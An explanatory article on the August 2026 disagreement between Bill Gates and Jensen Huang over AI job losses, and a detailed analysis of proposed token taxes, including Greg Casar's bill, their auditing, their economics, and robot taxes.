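# Jensen Huang's disagreement with Bill Gates over taxing AI and protecting jobs

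## What Gates proposed and how Huang answered

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed publicly in late August 2026 about how artificial intelligence will affect jobs and how governments should respond. Gates expects AI to destroy many jobs permanently. He wants governments to tax the use of AI and robots and to reserve some kinds of work for people. Huang expects AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. He says he favors taxes, but he did not address the ones Gates proposed.

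How AI will affect employment is a separate question from whether to tax it. Someone who expects heavy job losses may still think a tax on AI is a poor way to prevent them. The tax could also appeal to people who expect more jobs overall, as a way to help those who lose theirs.

A *token* is a small unit of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces, often a short word or part of a longer one. AI companies measure their customers' use in tokens and bill for it, and a *token tax* is a tax on that use. A *payroll tax* is a tax on wages, shared by employer and worker. In the United States, it funds Social Security and Medicare, the public programs for pensions and older people's health care. *Net job creation* is the number of jobs created minus the number eliminated across the whole economy. If AI eliminated ten million jobs and led to twelve million new ones, net job creation would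 be two million, even if nobody who lost a job got one of the new ones.

### The essay and the interview

Gates posted *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), an essay of nearly 6,000 words, on his website early on Wednesday, 26 August. He also gave interviews to several outlets. He told The New York Times, in an interview that also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), that he was speaking up now because AI had improved far beyond his expectations and the industry had ignored milestones that it once said would warrant more caution. He was most shaken by Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, which he judged to be in a meaningful sense better than he is at programming, the subject he knows best.

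Nvidia reported its quarterly results on the same Wednesday, and Huang gave interviews about them, including one with *The Claman Countdown*, a Fox Business program. Fox posted a preview about Nvidia's profit margins at 9:45 that evening, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026). By the early morning of 28 August, Fortune had quoted the exchange about Gates in *'I'm in favor of taxes,' says Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (Pringle, 2026). The interview therefore most likely aired on 27 August, the day after the essay.

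Pringle and the other reporters who wrote up the exchange reported Huang's answers but not the question that prompted them. Huang was speaking for a few minutes in an interview about earnings, while Gates had prepared a long essay, so Huang may have a fuller answer than the one he gave.

### Why Gates expects fewer jobs

Gates told the Times that past breakthroughs created more jobs than they eliminated, but he is in disbelief that people in the industry expect this to happen again. In the abridged text that Stu Bykofsky's website republished as Gates's *Guest essay*, he contrasts AI with the standard example, the move of American workers from farms to offices. That move took several generations, and the new jobs required human cognition, which no machine could then supply. AI can substitute for human cognition. A bookkeeper who loses a job to software can't count on finding other desk work,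 because similar software may soon do that too.

For now, errors keep employers from letting AI work without supervision. Gates recalls that, not long ago, AI models could not solve a simple Sudoku puzzle or count the R's in "strawberry". He thinks researchers are fixing this quickly with models that check their own work. CBS News' *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI's impact on American jobs* quotes him as saying the turning point will come when AI "provides nearly error-free work". Companies will then have every economic incentive to let AI run alone, because they will no longer have to pay a person to check its output.

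Gates expects this to happen over about a decade, in law, customer service, medicine, software and manufacturing at once. Thurrott's *Bill Gates Issues a Strident Warning About AI* quotes him explaining that so many fields are affected because AI can "see, listen, speak, and reason" and will eventually do physical work as smoothly as a person. Robots are less advanced, but he thinks they will begin to compete for some tasks in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. The breadth matters to his argument as much as the speed, because in earlier transitions one industry could hire while another shed workers. He told the Times that if AI spreads through the whole economy, industries will have little room to absorb workers laid off elsewhere.

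Gates doubts that many employers who want to keep their staff could do so for long. The first company to replace people with machines can cut its costs and then its prices, and its rivals must do the same or fall behind. *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Be 'Worst Source of Injustice'*, in International Business Times, quotes him calling this a "vicious cycle". His example is a worker paid $20 an hour who loses the job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. He does not blame the companies, which in his view are responding to market incentives. But if competition drives the replacement, appeals to employers' consciences will not stop it, which is why all his proposals are addressed to governments.

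Gates does not expect job losses from AI to pass with the economic cycle, unlike those of the Great Depression. American unemployment reached roughly 25 percent in 1933 and stayed in double digits for much of the next decade, but it fell once demand, investment and growth returned. Gates allows that AI may never push unemployment that high. However, he thinks entry-level and mid-level jobs are most at risk, while most of the new jobs will require skills that take many years to learn.

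Gates concludes that there will be some new jobs but, "without the right policies", far fewer than exist today. His forecast assumes that governments do little, so he would not be proved wrong if they acted and employment held up. He told GeekWire, a technology news site, that job losses will reach rich countries first. In the poorest countries, he expects AI to do more good than harm because doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce there. He said in an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) that he would stake his reputation on AI being very bad for the job market.

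Gates's argument is strongest on why this time might be different and weaker on how many jobs will be lost overall. AI's ability to do a task does not determine how many people will work in the field, since cheaper work can bring in more customers. Gates accepts this for "a few areas like software engineering", where he expects lower costs to create new demand that offsets part of the loss, as long as people remain better at some of the tasks, such as design. He treats such fields as exceptions. If they turned out to be common, much of his forecast would be wrong, and Huang's disagreement with him is close to this point. Gates describes white-collar jobs as "being hit modestly" so far, with the clearest losses among young workers. He projects the further losses from how fast the technology is improving.

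### New institutions, reserved work and new taxes

Gates gives the highest priority to building institutions. He argues that no existing agency was designed for a technology that spreads so fast and affects so many parts of life at once. He wants each country to have a body that can set priorities across its government, and Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* lists national security, employment, education, taxation and health among the areas the body would coordinate. The alternative, he says, is to divide the problem among "multiple bureaucratic fiefdoms". He thinks leaders should start by regularly convening economists, technologists, labor experts, business leaders and workers to find out where present institutions are failing and what new powers they may need. In his view, AI companies may offer ideas but should not lead, partly because some of the issues are outside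 their expertise and partly because the decisions are not theirs to make in a democracy.

Gates also proposes an international organization, because national bodies cannot deal with risks that cross borders. The Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body* highlights this point. Gates names three models: nuclear site inspections, the common rules of international aviation, and the treaties that protect the ozone layer. He says the countries that host the leading AI developers, or that control critical parts of the supply chain, should start meeting now to agree on shared norms, before competition makes cooperation harder.

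The clearest example of what such institutions might enforce is monitoring of any AI model that can design new molecules. Gates told GeekWire that governments should require it for free and commercial models alike, because someone could use such a model to engineer a disease. He contrasted this with the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, which asks AI companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release and rules out any licensing requirement. Gates wanted to know what threshold the testers are looking for and what happens when a model crosses it. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," he said.

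To protect jobs, Gates proposes that society reserve some work for people even if machines could do it, much as it might leave land undeveloped in a nature reserve. He calls this work "Human Reserved". Some of it would stay with people permanently, and some only until those who do it now finish their careers.

He would also tax AI tokens and robots. An American employer who hires a person pays payroll tax on the wages, while one who buys a robot can usually deduct the cost at once as a business expense, and Gates thinks this difference encourages companies to choose machines. The new taxes would make replacing workers somewhat less attractive and help pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. Hindustan Times' *Three Takeaways From Bill Gates's 5,784-Word Warning on AI* adds that they would make up for income tax lost if fewer people work. Gates has argued for a robot tax for about nine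 years. He told Axios that the change to the tax system would be the biggest in his lifetime, at a time when politics is more polarized than he has ever known it.

### Slowing job losses and slowing AI

Gates writes that his tax would slow the rush away from human labor "a little". It would influence employers choosing between a person and a machine, but leave AI companies free to build stronger models as fast as they can. Any effect on those companies' progress would be indirect, through lower earnings from their customers.

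Gates writes, in a passage that Gizmodo quoted, that he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI advances worldwide, but he doesn't expect anyone to produce one because the geopolitical and economic incentives against it are too strong. Some coverage blurred this, including the agency report that NDTV ran as *Either Greatest Equaliser Or Worst Source Of Injustice*, which said he would likely support a plan "to ease the entry into the AI era", a much milder goal than a slowdown. Gates does think an easier entry is possible, and he means his proposals as a start on it, assuming that AI will keep advancing.

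The distinction also matters for Huang, who had spent part of the summer arguing against people who want to restrain AI. In July he told Axios (2026) that "science fiction" about AI should not influence policy and that overreaction could slow its adoption and weaken America's competitive edge. A tax that makes AI more expensive to use would slow adoption to some degree even if it did not affect research, so his argument also counts against a token tax, though he was not discussing one at the time.

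### What Huang said

Pringle has the fullest account of the interview. Huang said, "I'm in favor of taxes," and described them as a great way for productive people to contribute to society. He added that there were probably lots of different ways to approach the matter. He spoke warmly of Gates but said, "I don't see what he sees. I see something very, very different," so his remedies would be "a little different" as well. Huang seems cool toward Gates's proposals because he disagrees with him about the problem.

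Huang sees AI as a "net job creator at a scale that we have never seen". He argued that revolutionary technologies have eliminated some jobs in the past but created many new ones. He also argued that most companies want to grow, so when they become more productive and profitable, they invest the gains in expansion and hire people instead of laying them off.

Huang also said that "hundreds of thousands of jobs are being created as we speak" (Fore, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*). He listed chip plants, packaging plants (which enclose and connect finished chips), computer plants and "AI factories", his term for data centers. He presented this as the reindustrialization of the United States, with many skilled manual workers alongside the white-collar ones.

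Huang said that everybody's job will change, including his own, and that some jobs will go. In *AI job disruption inevitable, but tech will be net job creator*, a report by the Indian news agency ANI that ran in The Tribune, he accepts that many jobs will face disruption and that society must be "sensible", "sensitive" and "supportive" about it. This is consistent with his prediction of a net gain in jobs, which can still involve many losses. He and Gates therefore agree on more than the headlines suggested. Both expect large numbers of people to lose their present work, and both think those people should have help.

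Gates had already explained that he thinks the historical precedents no longer apply because machines can now do the thinking work that displaced workers used to move into. Huang cited the precedents again but, in the published quotations, did not say why they should still hold despite that change. His point about growth is the better reply, because it does not depend on AI resembling earlier machines. It requires only that companies want to expand and need more people to do so. But if AI becomes as reliable and cheap as Gates expects, a growing company might expand by buying more tokens instead of hiring.

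Their forecasts also cover different periods. Gates is describing roughly the next ten years. Huang gave no date, and the jobs he could point to come from the current building boom. Both would predict a surge of construction work in 2026, so that surge cannot show which of them will be right in the mid-2030s.

### What he rejected, and what he left open

Pringle reports that Huang disagrees with the proposal to tax tokens and robots, which is a fair reading of his remarks overall. In the quoted remarks, however, Huang only distances himself from Gates's remedies as a group. He doesn't call either tax a mistake or argue against it, and he doesn't mention reserved work or new institutions.

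Huang's views on regulation suggest how he might answer Gates's call for institutions. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September he urged governments to rely on existing laws rather than new AI regulation. He was responding to predictions that AI will end the world by 2030, not to Gates, and gave those predictions a "0% chance". Still, someone who thinks existing laws are enough is unlikely to want a new international body to inspect AI.

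Huang did not name any of the "different" remedies. The closest he came was in an Associated Press interview two months earlier (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*), when he called for new social norms and for everybody to engage with AI. That is advice to workers and society, and it involves no tax or spending program. Gates therefore has proposals that people can cost and criticize, while Huang has accepted that displaced workers need support without saying who should provide it or pay for it.

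Pringle opens by noting that Huang is "perfectly fine" with proposals to tax the very rich more, but that remark was not a response to Gates. Huang made it on 6 January 2026, more than seven months before the essay. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia CEO Says He's 'Perfectly Fine' With Billionaires Tax* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Television had asked him about a proposed billionaires' tax in California, where he lives. Such a tax falls on wealthy people, whatever their companies make, and does not affect the price of a token or a robot, so accepting it does not commit Huang to any position on Gates's proposals.

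### What each man has at stake

Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to produce tokens. Huang described its role on a podcast, in Patel's *Jensen Huang*: "The input is electrons, the output is tokens. In the middle is Nvidia." In the quarter it reported on the day of Gates's essay, the company took in $96.2 billion, including $89 billion from data centers, according to Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Nvidia CEO defends AI financing push, says risks remain low*. It has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest sellers of tokens, and is providing $105 billion in financial support for a computing campus in Ohio where OpenAI is the expected tenant. A token tax would fall on the product that Nvidia's customers sell, and anything that reduced their sales would eventually reduce their orders for chips. But Huang said in the Fox interview that demand for AI is so strong that only a shortage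 of computing power holds the AI companies back. Under those conditions, a small tax could cut into their profits well before it reduced Nvidia's sales.

Huang praises jobs that Nvidia depends on. Fore points out that the company cannot grow unless electricians, plumbers and technicians build the data centers that house its chips.

Before Huang spoke, Gates had told the Times that executives who are worried in private keep quiet in public because they are trying to raise "the next trillion dollars". That may be true of some of them, but it is not evidence about employment, and Huang's forecast could be both self-serving and correct.

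Gates also has interests at stake, which he discloses. He left Microsoft's board in 2020 but still has deep financial ties to the technology industry, and he says the profits from his investments will go to the Gates Foundation. The Free Press Journal's *Bill Gates Warns 'AI Transition Will Be One Of History's Most Turbulent* noted that the foundation works with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. A tax on AI would tend to lower the value of such investments, so Gates is arguing against his own holdings, which gives his position some credibility that Huang's lacks. The one exception is that he wants the tax designed so that it does not slow purely beneficial uses of AI, such as cheaper medicine and education, where his foundation plans to use it.

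## A tax on AI tokens

In August 2026, almost three weeks before Gates published his essay, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to tax AI tokens. A bill, unlike an essay, has to specify who pays the tax, on what amount and at what rate. The investor Mark Cuban, DuckDuckGo's founder Gabriel Weinberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have each suggested a simpler version. All four proposals would collect the tax through AI companies, which would probably pass part of it on to customers through higher prices.

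### The Casar bill

Casar introduced the bill on 6 August with two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). The tax would apply to companies that develop or modify large AI models or sell access to them. Each year, a company would pay the larger of two amounts, as the legislation-tracking service PRIA explains in its *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. One is 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models processed. The other is 3 percent of what customers paid for its AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies. Casar told The New York Times' DealBook newsletter, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, that he uses two measures because companies might otherwise escape the tax by redefining the token.

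At these rates, most companies would in effect pay a sales tax. A company that sold tokens worth $10 billion for $10 billion would owe $200 million by the token calculation and $300 million by the sales calculation, so it would pay $300 million. The token calculation would matter only if a company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its sales, which could happen if it gave many tokens to free users.

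Both percentages would rise with unemployment. The starting rates would apply while U-4 is at or below 5 percent. U-4 is slightly broader than the headline unemployment rate, since it also counts people who have given up looking for work because they think there is none for them. The tax would begin a year after the bill became law, and the Treasury could suspend or adjust it in an extraordinary national emergency.

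All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, modeled on the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of people during the Great Depression. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care, elder care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be full-time, with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training each year. Casar told DealBook that he finds a small universal basic income "dystopic" because Americans want to work, and that training alone would not be enough during mass unemployment.

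The starting rate would pay for few jobs compared with the losses that Casar fears. At 3 percent, every $100 billion of taxed sales would bring in $3 billion a year, enough to employ 40,000 people if each job cost $75,000 in wages, benefits and administration. One percentage point of American unemployment is about 1.7 million people. Employing them all at that cost would take about $128 billion a year, which would require more than $4 trillion in taxed sales. The program could therefore offset a large rise in unemployment only if the tax rate rose steeply or AI sales became enormous.

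The bill has not had a recorded vote and will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Casar would have to introduce it again. His prospects in the House have improved because Democrats won both chambers in November and their leaders on the tax-writing committees have made taxes on AI and data centers a priority, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Casar will again lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet weekly with incoming Speaker Hakeem Jeffries, as Birenbaum (2026) reports in *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority*.

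However, most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto them until January 2029. Democrats also agree less about which taxes to raise than about which benefits to expand, according to AP's *Democrats eye big spending and tax rewrites*. Ron Wyden, the likely chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, has his own plan to end a tax break for data center equipment and create a separate excise tax. Elizabeth Warren would tax data centers' energy use, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Republicans are also divided. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad", while Senator Mike Rounds said it would send development elsewhere. A token tax is unlikely to become law under Trump, but a House vote in 2027 could make it part of the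 Democrats' program for 2028.

### Fixed charges and percentage surcharges

Cuban proposed charging commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. He estimated that the tax would raise $10 billion a year to reduce the federal debt, according to BeInCrypto's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. At 50 cents per million, raising that much would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year.

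The other two proposals would set the tax as a percentage. Weinberg, in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, suggests a surcharge of about 10 percent on token charges and says DuckDuckGo would be willing to pay it. He proposes putting the money in a separate fund reserved by law for displaced workers and deciding later how to spend it, since nobody yet knows which industries will lose the most jobs. In a 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of AI models. He acknowledged it was against his economic interest but called it "a reasonable solution", according to The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026).

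Suppose a company replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year with an AI system that uses 500 million tokens a year. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would come to $250 a year whatever the tokens cost, while a percentage surcharge would depend on their price. The prices below are illustrative.

| Price per million tokens | Yearly token bill | Fixed charge of 50 cents per million | 10% surcharge | 3% levy |
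|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5,000 | $250 | $500 | $150 |
| $1 | $500 | $250 | $50 | $15 |
| $0.10 | $50 | $250 | $5 | $1.50 |

As tokens become cheaper, the fixed charge takes up more of the bill. It adds 5 percent to the cost when a million tokens cost $10, but at 10 cents it is five times the tokens' price. Congress could keep lowering the charge, but each token would then bring in less. According to The AI Daily Brief, the economist David Friedman made this objection to Cuban's plan and said token prices had fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. That figure probably describes the cost of an answer of a given quality. The same newsletter reported in May 2026 that token prices were rising and that companies were limiting experiments as a result.

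A percentage surcharge stays in proportion to the token bill, but as the bill falls, it raises less from the same replaced worker, dropping from $500 to $5 in the table. This weakens Weinberg's comparison with payroll tax, which he puts at about 10 percent for employers. At that rate, the government would collect $5,000 on a $50,000 salary but only $500 on a $5,000 token bill.

Total revenue could still grow if people used many more tokens as the price fell. If the price fell to a tenth and people used twenty times as many tokens as a result, spending on tokens would double, and so would the revenue from a percentage surcharge.

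None of these taxes would change the employer's decision in the example. At $10 per million tokens, the tax would have to be about $45,000, or 900 percent, for the AI system to cost as much as the worker. Real systems also need software, maintenance and people to check the output, so the gap is often narrower. A small tax could change the decision where the two costs were already close, which fits the modest effect Gates expects.

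### Checking the count

Tax officials would need a way to check what AI companies report. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose one in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They favor a tax set as a percentage of the token bill, so an AI company that charged a dollar for tokens would owe 10 cents at a 10 percent rate. The cloud company whose computers run the model would keep independent records, work out the tax and report it to the government.

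They want a separate record keeper because only the AI company can see everything its model does. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so a company can choose the count that suits it. It can also secretly run a cheaper model than the customer ordered. Many models produce hidden tokens while they reason, and an outsider who sees only the final answer cannot count them.

The audit has three stages:

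1. The cloud company compares the reported count with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that does not settle the matter, the government charges a standard amount, based on average use of that kind of model. Norway has used a similar method to tax oil companies.
3. If there is no reliable standard amount either, the AI company must show outside auditors how its model produced the tokens.

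Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the first two stages work, so for now every audit would have to go to the third. AI companies would resist that stage most, because it could expose trade secrets. The scheme is also less independent when one company owns both the model and the computers, as Google does.

Other research supports this caution. *Token Inflation* (2026) examined three methods for catching AI companies that overcharge customers by overstating token use. One method predicts how long a model's hidden reasoning should be, another checks whether the reasoning makes sense, and the third looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. All three make cheating harder, but a company can still adapt and avoid detection, because none measures the tokens actually used. Better proof would need secure hardware, cryptography or a trusted outsider who runs the request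 again. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes such a billing system, which ties the model, its computation, the token count and the charge to a single request.

A percentage tax on sales would avoid much of this difficulty. Tax officials would mainly need to know how much customers paid, which they already check for other sales taxes. An AI company that overcharged customers would also increase its tax bill, unless it hid the income. Token counts matter more for Cuban's fixed charge and for the part of Casar's tax that covers tokens nobody paid for. A fixed charge would also tax the same content more in some languages than in others. By Friedman's figures, the same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some less common languages.

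A *compute tax*, on the computing power or equipment used to train or run AI, would be easier to audit, but Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax. They give the example of a model that writes the code for a website. If engineers halve the computing it needs, the compute tax halves too, even though the model does the same work. They say a token tax would stay the same because the model uses the same number of tokens. This is true of a fixed charge per token, but the percentage tax they propose would also fall if the company passed its savings on to customers.

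A compute tax would also make developing new models more expensive, since training uses huge amounts of computing power. Unlike a token tax, it could fall directly on the chips Nvidia sells.

### Taxing consumers or taxing production

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) support token taxes on AI services that people buy for themselves, such as a personal chatbot subscription, but would exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else. They also oppose compute taxes, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, but the company had no part in the analysis.

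A tax on business use of AI can push companies into wasteful choices. Suppose a company can prepare a report with $100 worth of AI or $105 worth of staff time and older software. A 10 percent tax raises the cost of the AI to $110, so the company uses staff and older software instead. Producing the same report now takes $5 more of the economy's resources, and the government collects nothing from the tax. If the tax fell on the finished report instead, the company would still have a reason to produce it as cheaply as possible.

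Taxes on business use can also build up along a supply chain. Suppose the tax rate is 10 percent, and an AI company sells $100 of tokens to a software firm and pays $10 in tax. The software firm uses the tokens to run an AI bookkeeping service, and the tax raises the price of that service from $200 to $210. If the service is also taxed, that adds another $21. The total tax is $31, more than 15 percent of the original $200 price, while a tax on the final sale alone would be $20.

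These are good reasons to exempt businesses if the purpose is to raise money with as little harm to the economy as possible. But the exemption would also cover AI systems that replace workers, so the company in the earlier example that replaced its $50,000 worker would pay no token tax. Korinek and Lockwood accept this because they want the tax to replace lost revenue and would help people through the wider system of taxes and benefits. Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which is meant to stop the tax system from encouraging employers to replace people, but their tax could not do this because they also exempt business use.

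The case for exempting businesses depends on conditions that could change. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, model an economy in which taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual work instead. They think this may happen if AI becomes good enough at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Korinek and Lockwood also expect consumer taxes to become inadequate if AI systems eventually run companies by themselves and reinvest most of what they earn.

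### Raising money and slowing AI

Casar wants his tax both to slow job losses and to pay for new jobs. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, published by the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel argue that these aims conflict. A tax that greatly reduces AI use leaves little to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

Which of these happens depends on how customers respond. Suppose they spend $100 billion a year on AI and the government adds a 10 percent tax. If use falls by only 2 percent, the tax raises $9.8 billion but hardly slows AI. If use falls by 60 percent, AI slows sharply, but the tax raises only $4 billion. Between these extremes, a tax can do some of both. Raising the rate can bring in more money while reducing use, until the loss of customers outweighs the higher rate. So the tax could serve both of Casar's aims to some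 extent, but he cannot count on it to have a large effect on jobs and also raise a lot of money.

Gordon and Patel also question whether the government will need a token tax to replace lost revenue. They cite research by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, who modeled the federal budget under several AI scenarios, including large job losses. In every scenario, federal debt after three decades was lower than it would have been without AI, by 39 to 49 percent of GDP, because a larger economy produces more income to tax. Debt still rose well above today's level. Gordon and Patel conclude that the government should tax income from capital more effectively, since much of the gain from AI will probably go to investors. This would help the budget but would not guarantee any money for displaced workers.

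Casar (2026) replies in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* that employers could dismiss workers before AI companies become profitable, and that a tax on AI use would still raise money then. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt University survey (Ramzanali, 2026). But a company that makes no profit would have to pay a token tax from its investors' money or by raising prices, and established, profitable technology companies could afford the tax more easily.

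The Vanderbilt survey lists many other options, including taxes on data centers, chips, personal data, layoffs and windfall profits, as well as general changes such as a higher corporate tax. Ramzanali lists a token tax and a tax on AI revenue separately, while Casar's bill combines them. The survey does not recommend any one tax, although Ramzanali has publicly supported Casar's plan for a jobs program. The survey also cites an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies.

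*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) recommends matching each tax to a particular harm. A token tax suits a government that wants revenue linked to AI use. If the aim is to discourage layoffs or share profits, taxing layoffs or profits would be more direct.

### Open models and foreign providers

A company that downloads an *open-weight model*, which anyone can run on their own computers, has no token bill to tax. To protect innovation, Cuban would exempt open-source models and AI that runs on personal devices. Under his plan, the company in the example could avoid the $250 charge by switching to such a model.

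Casar tries to close this gap by making a company that runs an open-weight model owe the tax itself if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). This rule would be hard to enforce. A company might install a model in March, stop filling vacancies in June and blame weak sales. Tax officials would have to judge why it employed fewer people, and they might not know that it was running the model. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, but both still need research and would require governments to watch private computers much more closely than a sales tax does.

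If the United States taxed only American AI companies, customers could avoid the tax by buying from foreign ones. The technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey called Cuban's proposal a tax on American companies that would make foreign products more attractive. Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens according to where the customer is, so the tax would apply to an American customer's purchase even if the model ran abroad. Many countries already charge sales taxes on foreign digital services this way. However, the United States has threatened tariffs over other countries' taxes on digital companies, and it could face similar disputes if it taxed foreign AI companies.

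At low rates, few customers would try hard to avoid the tax. Three percent of $5,000 in spending on tokens is $150, probably less than the cost of setting up and maintaining another system. Customers would have more reason to avoid the tax as the rate rose, and under Casar's bill the rate would rise when unemployment did. More of them could therefore stop paying it just when the jobs program needed more money. Large companies could also run their own models more easily than small companies could, so more of the burden could fall on small businesses.

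### Sparing medicine and education

The uses that Gates wants to spare from the tax would be hard to separate from those he wants to tax, because a token meter records how much a customer uses, but not why. A hospital might use the same model to help diagnose patients and to replace the staff who prepare its bills. If the law exempted hospitals, it would also exempt replacing the billing staff. If it exempted only diagnosis, the hospital would have to separate the two uses, and tax officials would have to trust its figures or inspect what it asked the model to do. Confidential medical records would make inspections especially difficult.

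Some uses fit neither category. An AI system that diagnoses patients, for example, could make care cheaper but also reduce the need for doctors. Casar's bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses, which is simpler to administer because it depends partly on who the customer is. But this approach could exempt a nonprofit that replaces workers and tax a business that develops a useful drug.

Korinek and Lockwood's exemption for businesses would spare the hospital without anyone having to check how it used AI. But people who pay for a chatbot to explain a diagnosis or help with schoolwork would still be taxed, so the exemption would miss some of the uses Gates most wants to protect. A government could instead tax all use and give clinics and schools grants to cover the extra cost. At 3 percent, this would probably be cheaper and easier than policing exemptions.

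### The case for slowing automation

Some supporters want the slower adoption that most of these objections treat as a drawback. Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, called a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation" (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026). He was not discussing a token tax, but one on business use would also slow automation, though less directly. Johnson thinks that AI puts good jobs at risk and that governments need to prepare, according to PropertyCasualty360's *AI threatens jobs with dignity, says Nobel-winning economist* (2026).

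Johnson's work with the economist Daron Acemoglu helps explain why he might accept some lost output. They argue that new technology makes people broadly better off only if it makes workers more productive and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Irwin and colleagues apply this to Britain between about 1790 and 1830, when output per worker grew quickly but real wages stagnated. New jobs eventually came, but many people who had lost the old ones spent much of their working lives waiting for them. Slower adoption lets more people retrain, find other work or reach retirement before their jobs disappear. Casar makes a similar argument and calls slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug".

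The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replies in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that delay would also postpone the benefits of AI, including in drug development and weather forecasting. Much like Huang, it expects higher productivity to lower prices and increase demand for workers. It estimates that at most 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation. It also warns that AI investment would move abroad. That risk is greater for a compute tax than for a token tax based on the customer's location, because a company can build a data center in another country but cannot easily move its American customers there.

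How useful a delay would be depends partly on whose forecast is right. If Huang is right, slower adoption would give workers more time to move into new jobs but would also delay the growth he expects to create those jobs. If Gates is right, a delay would protect some people for several years, but governments would still need a lasting solution for later workers.

Weinberg argues for collecting money now because, even if AI creates as many jobs as it eliminates, the new ones may come later, and people will need money while they retrain and look for work. His argument does not depend on either forecast, so Huang could accept it as a reason for a token tax without changing his mind about the total number of jobs.

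## A tax on robots

Gates would tax robots as well as tokens, partly because he thinks payroll tax and the write-off for equipment favor machines over people. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". He is right that payroll tax can favor machines, but the write-off only lets businesses deduct the cost of a robot immediately, as they already do with wages.

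### A worker and a robot under current law

A corporation in the United States pays a federal tax of 21 percent on its profits. It can deduct wages in the year it pays them, but companies long had to spread at least part of the deduction for equipment over several years. In 2017 Congress allowed full *immediate expensing*, which means deducting the whole cost in the year of purchase. The rule began to phase out in 2023, and Congress restored it permanently in 2025.

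The employer also pays payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages (6.2 percent for Social Security and 1.45 percent for Medicare). The worker pays another 7.65 percent, while machines are not subject to payroll tax.

Suppose a company can spend $50,000 either on a year of someone's work or on a machine that would do the same work and then wear out. With payroll tax, the worker costs $53,825. Deducting that amount lowers the company's income tax by about $11,300, so the worker's final cost is about $42,520. Deducting the machine saves $10,500, so its final cost is $39,500. The machine is about $3,020 cheaper, and the payroll tax accounts for the whole difference.

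| | Cost before income tax | Cost after income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, if the employer bears the payroll tax | $53,825 | $42,520 |
| Worker, if lower pay covers the payroll tax | $50,000 | $39,500 |
| Robot, deducted at once | $50,000 | $39,500 |
| Robot, deducted over five years | $50,000 | $40,450 |

The last row assumes five equal deductions, starting in the year of purchase, and an interest rate of 5 percent. The company still deducts $50,000 in total, but waiting for most of the tax savings costs it about $950. Ending immediate expensing would therefore close only about a third of the gap. Even at an interest rate of 10 percent, the robot would remain cheaper than the worker.

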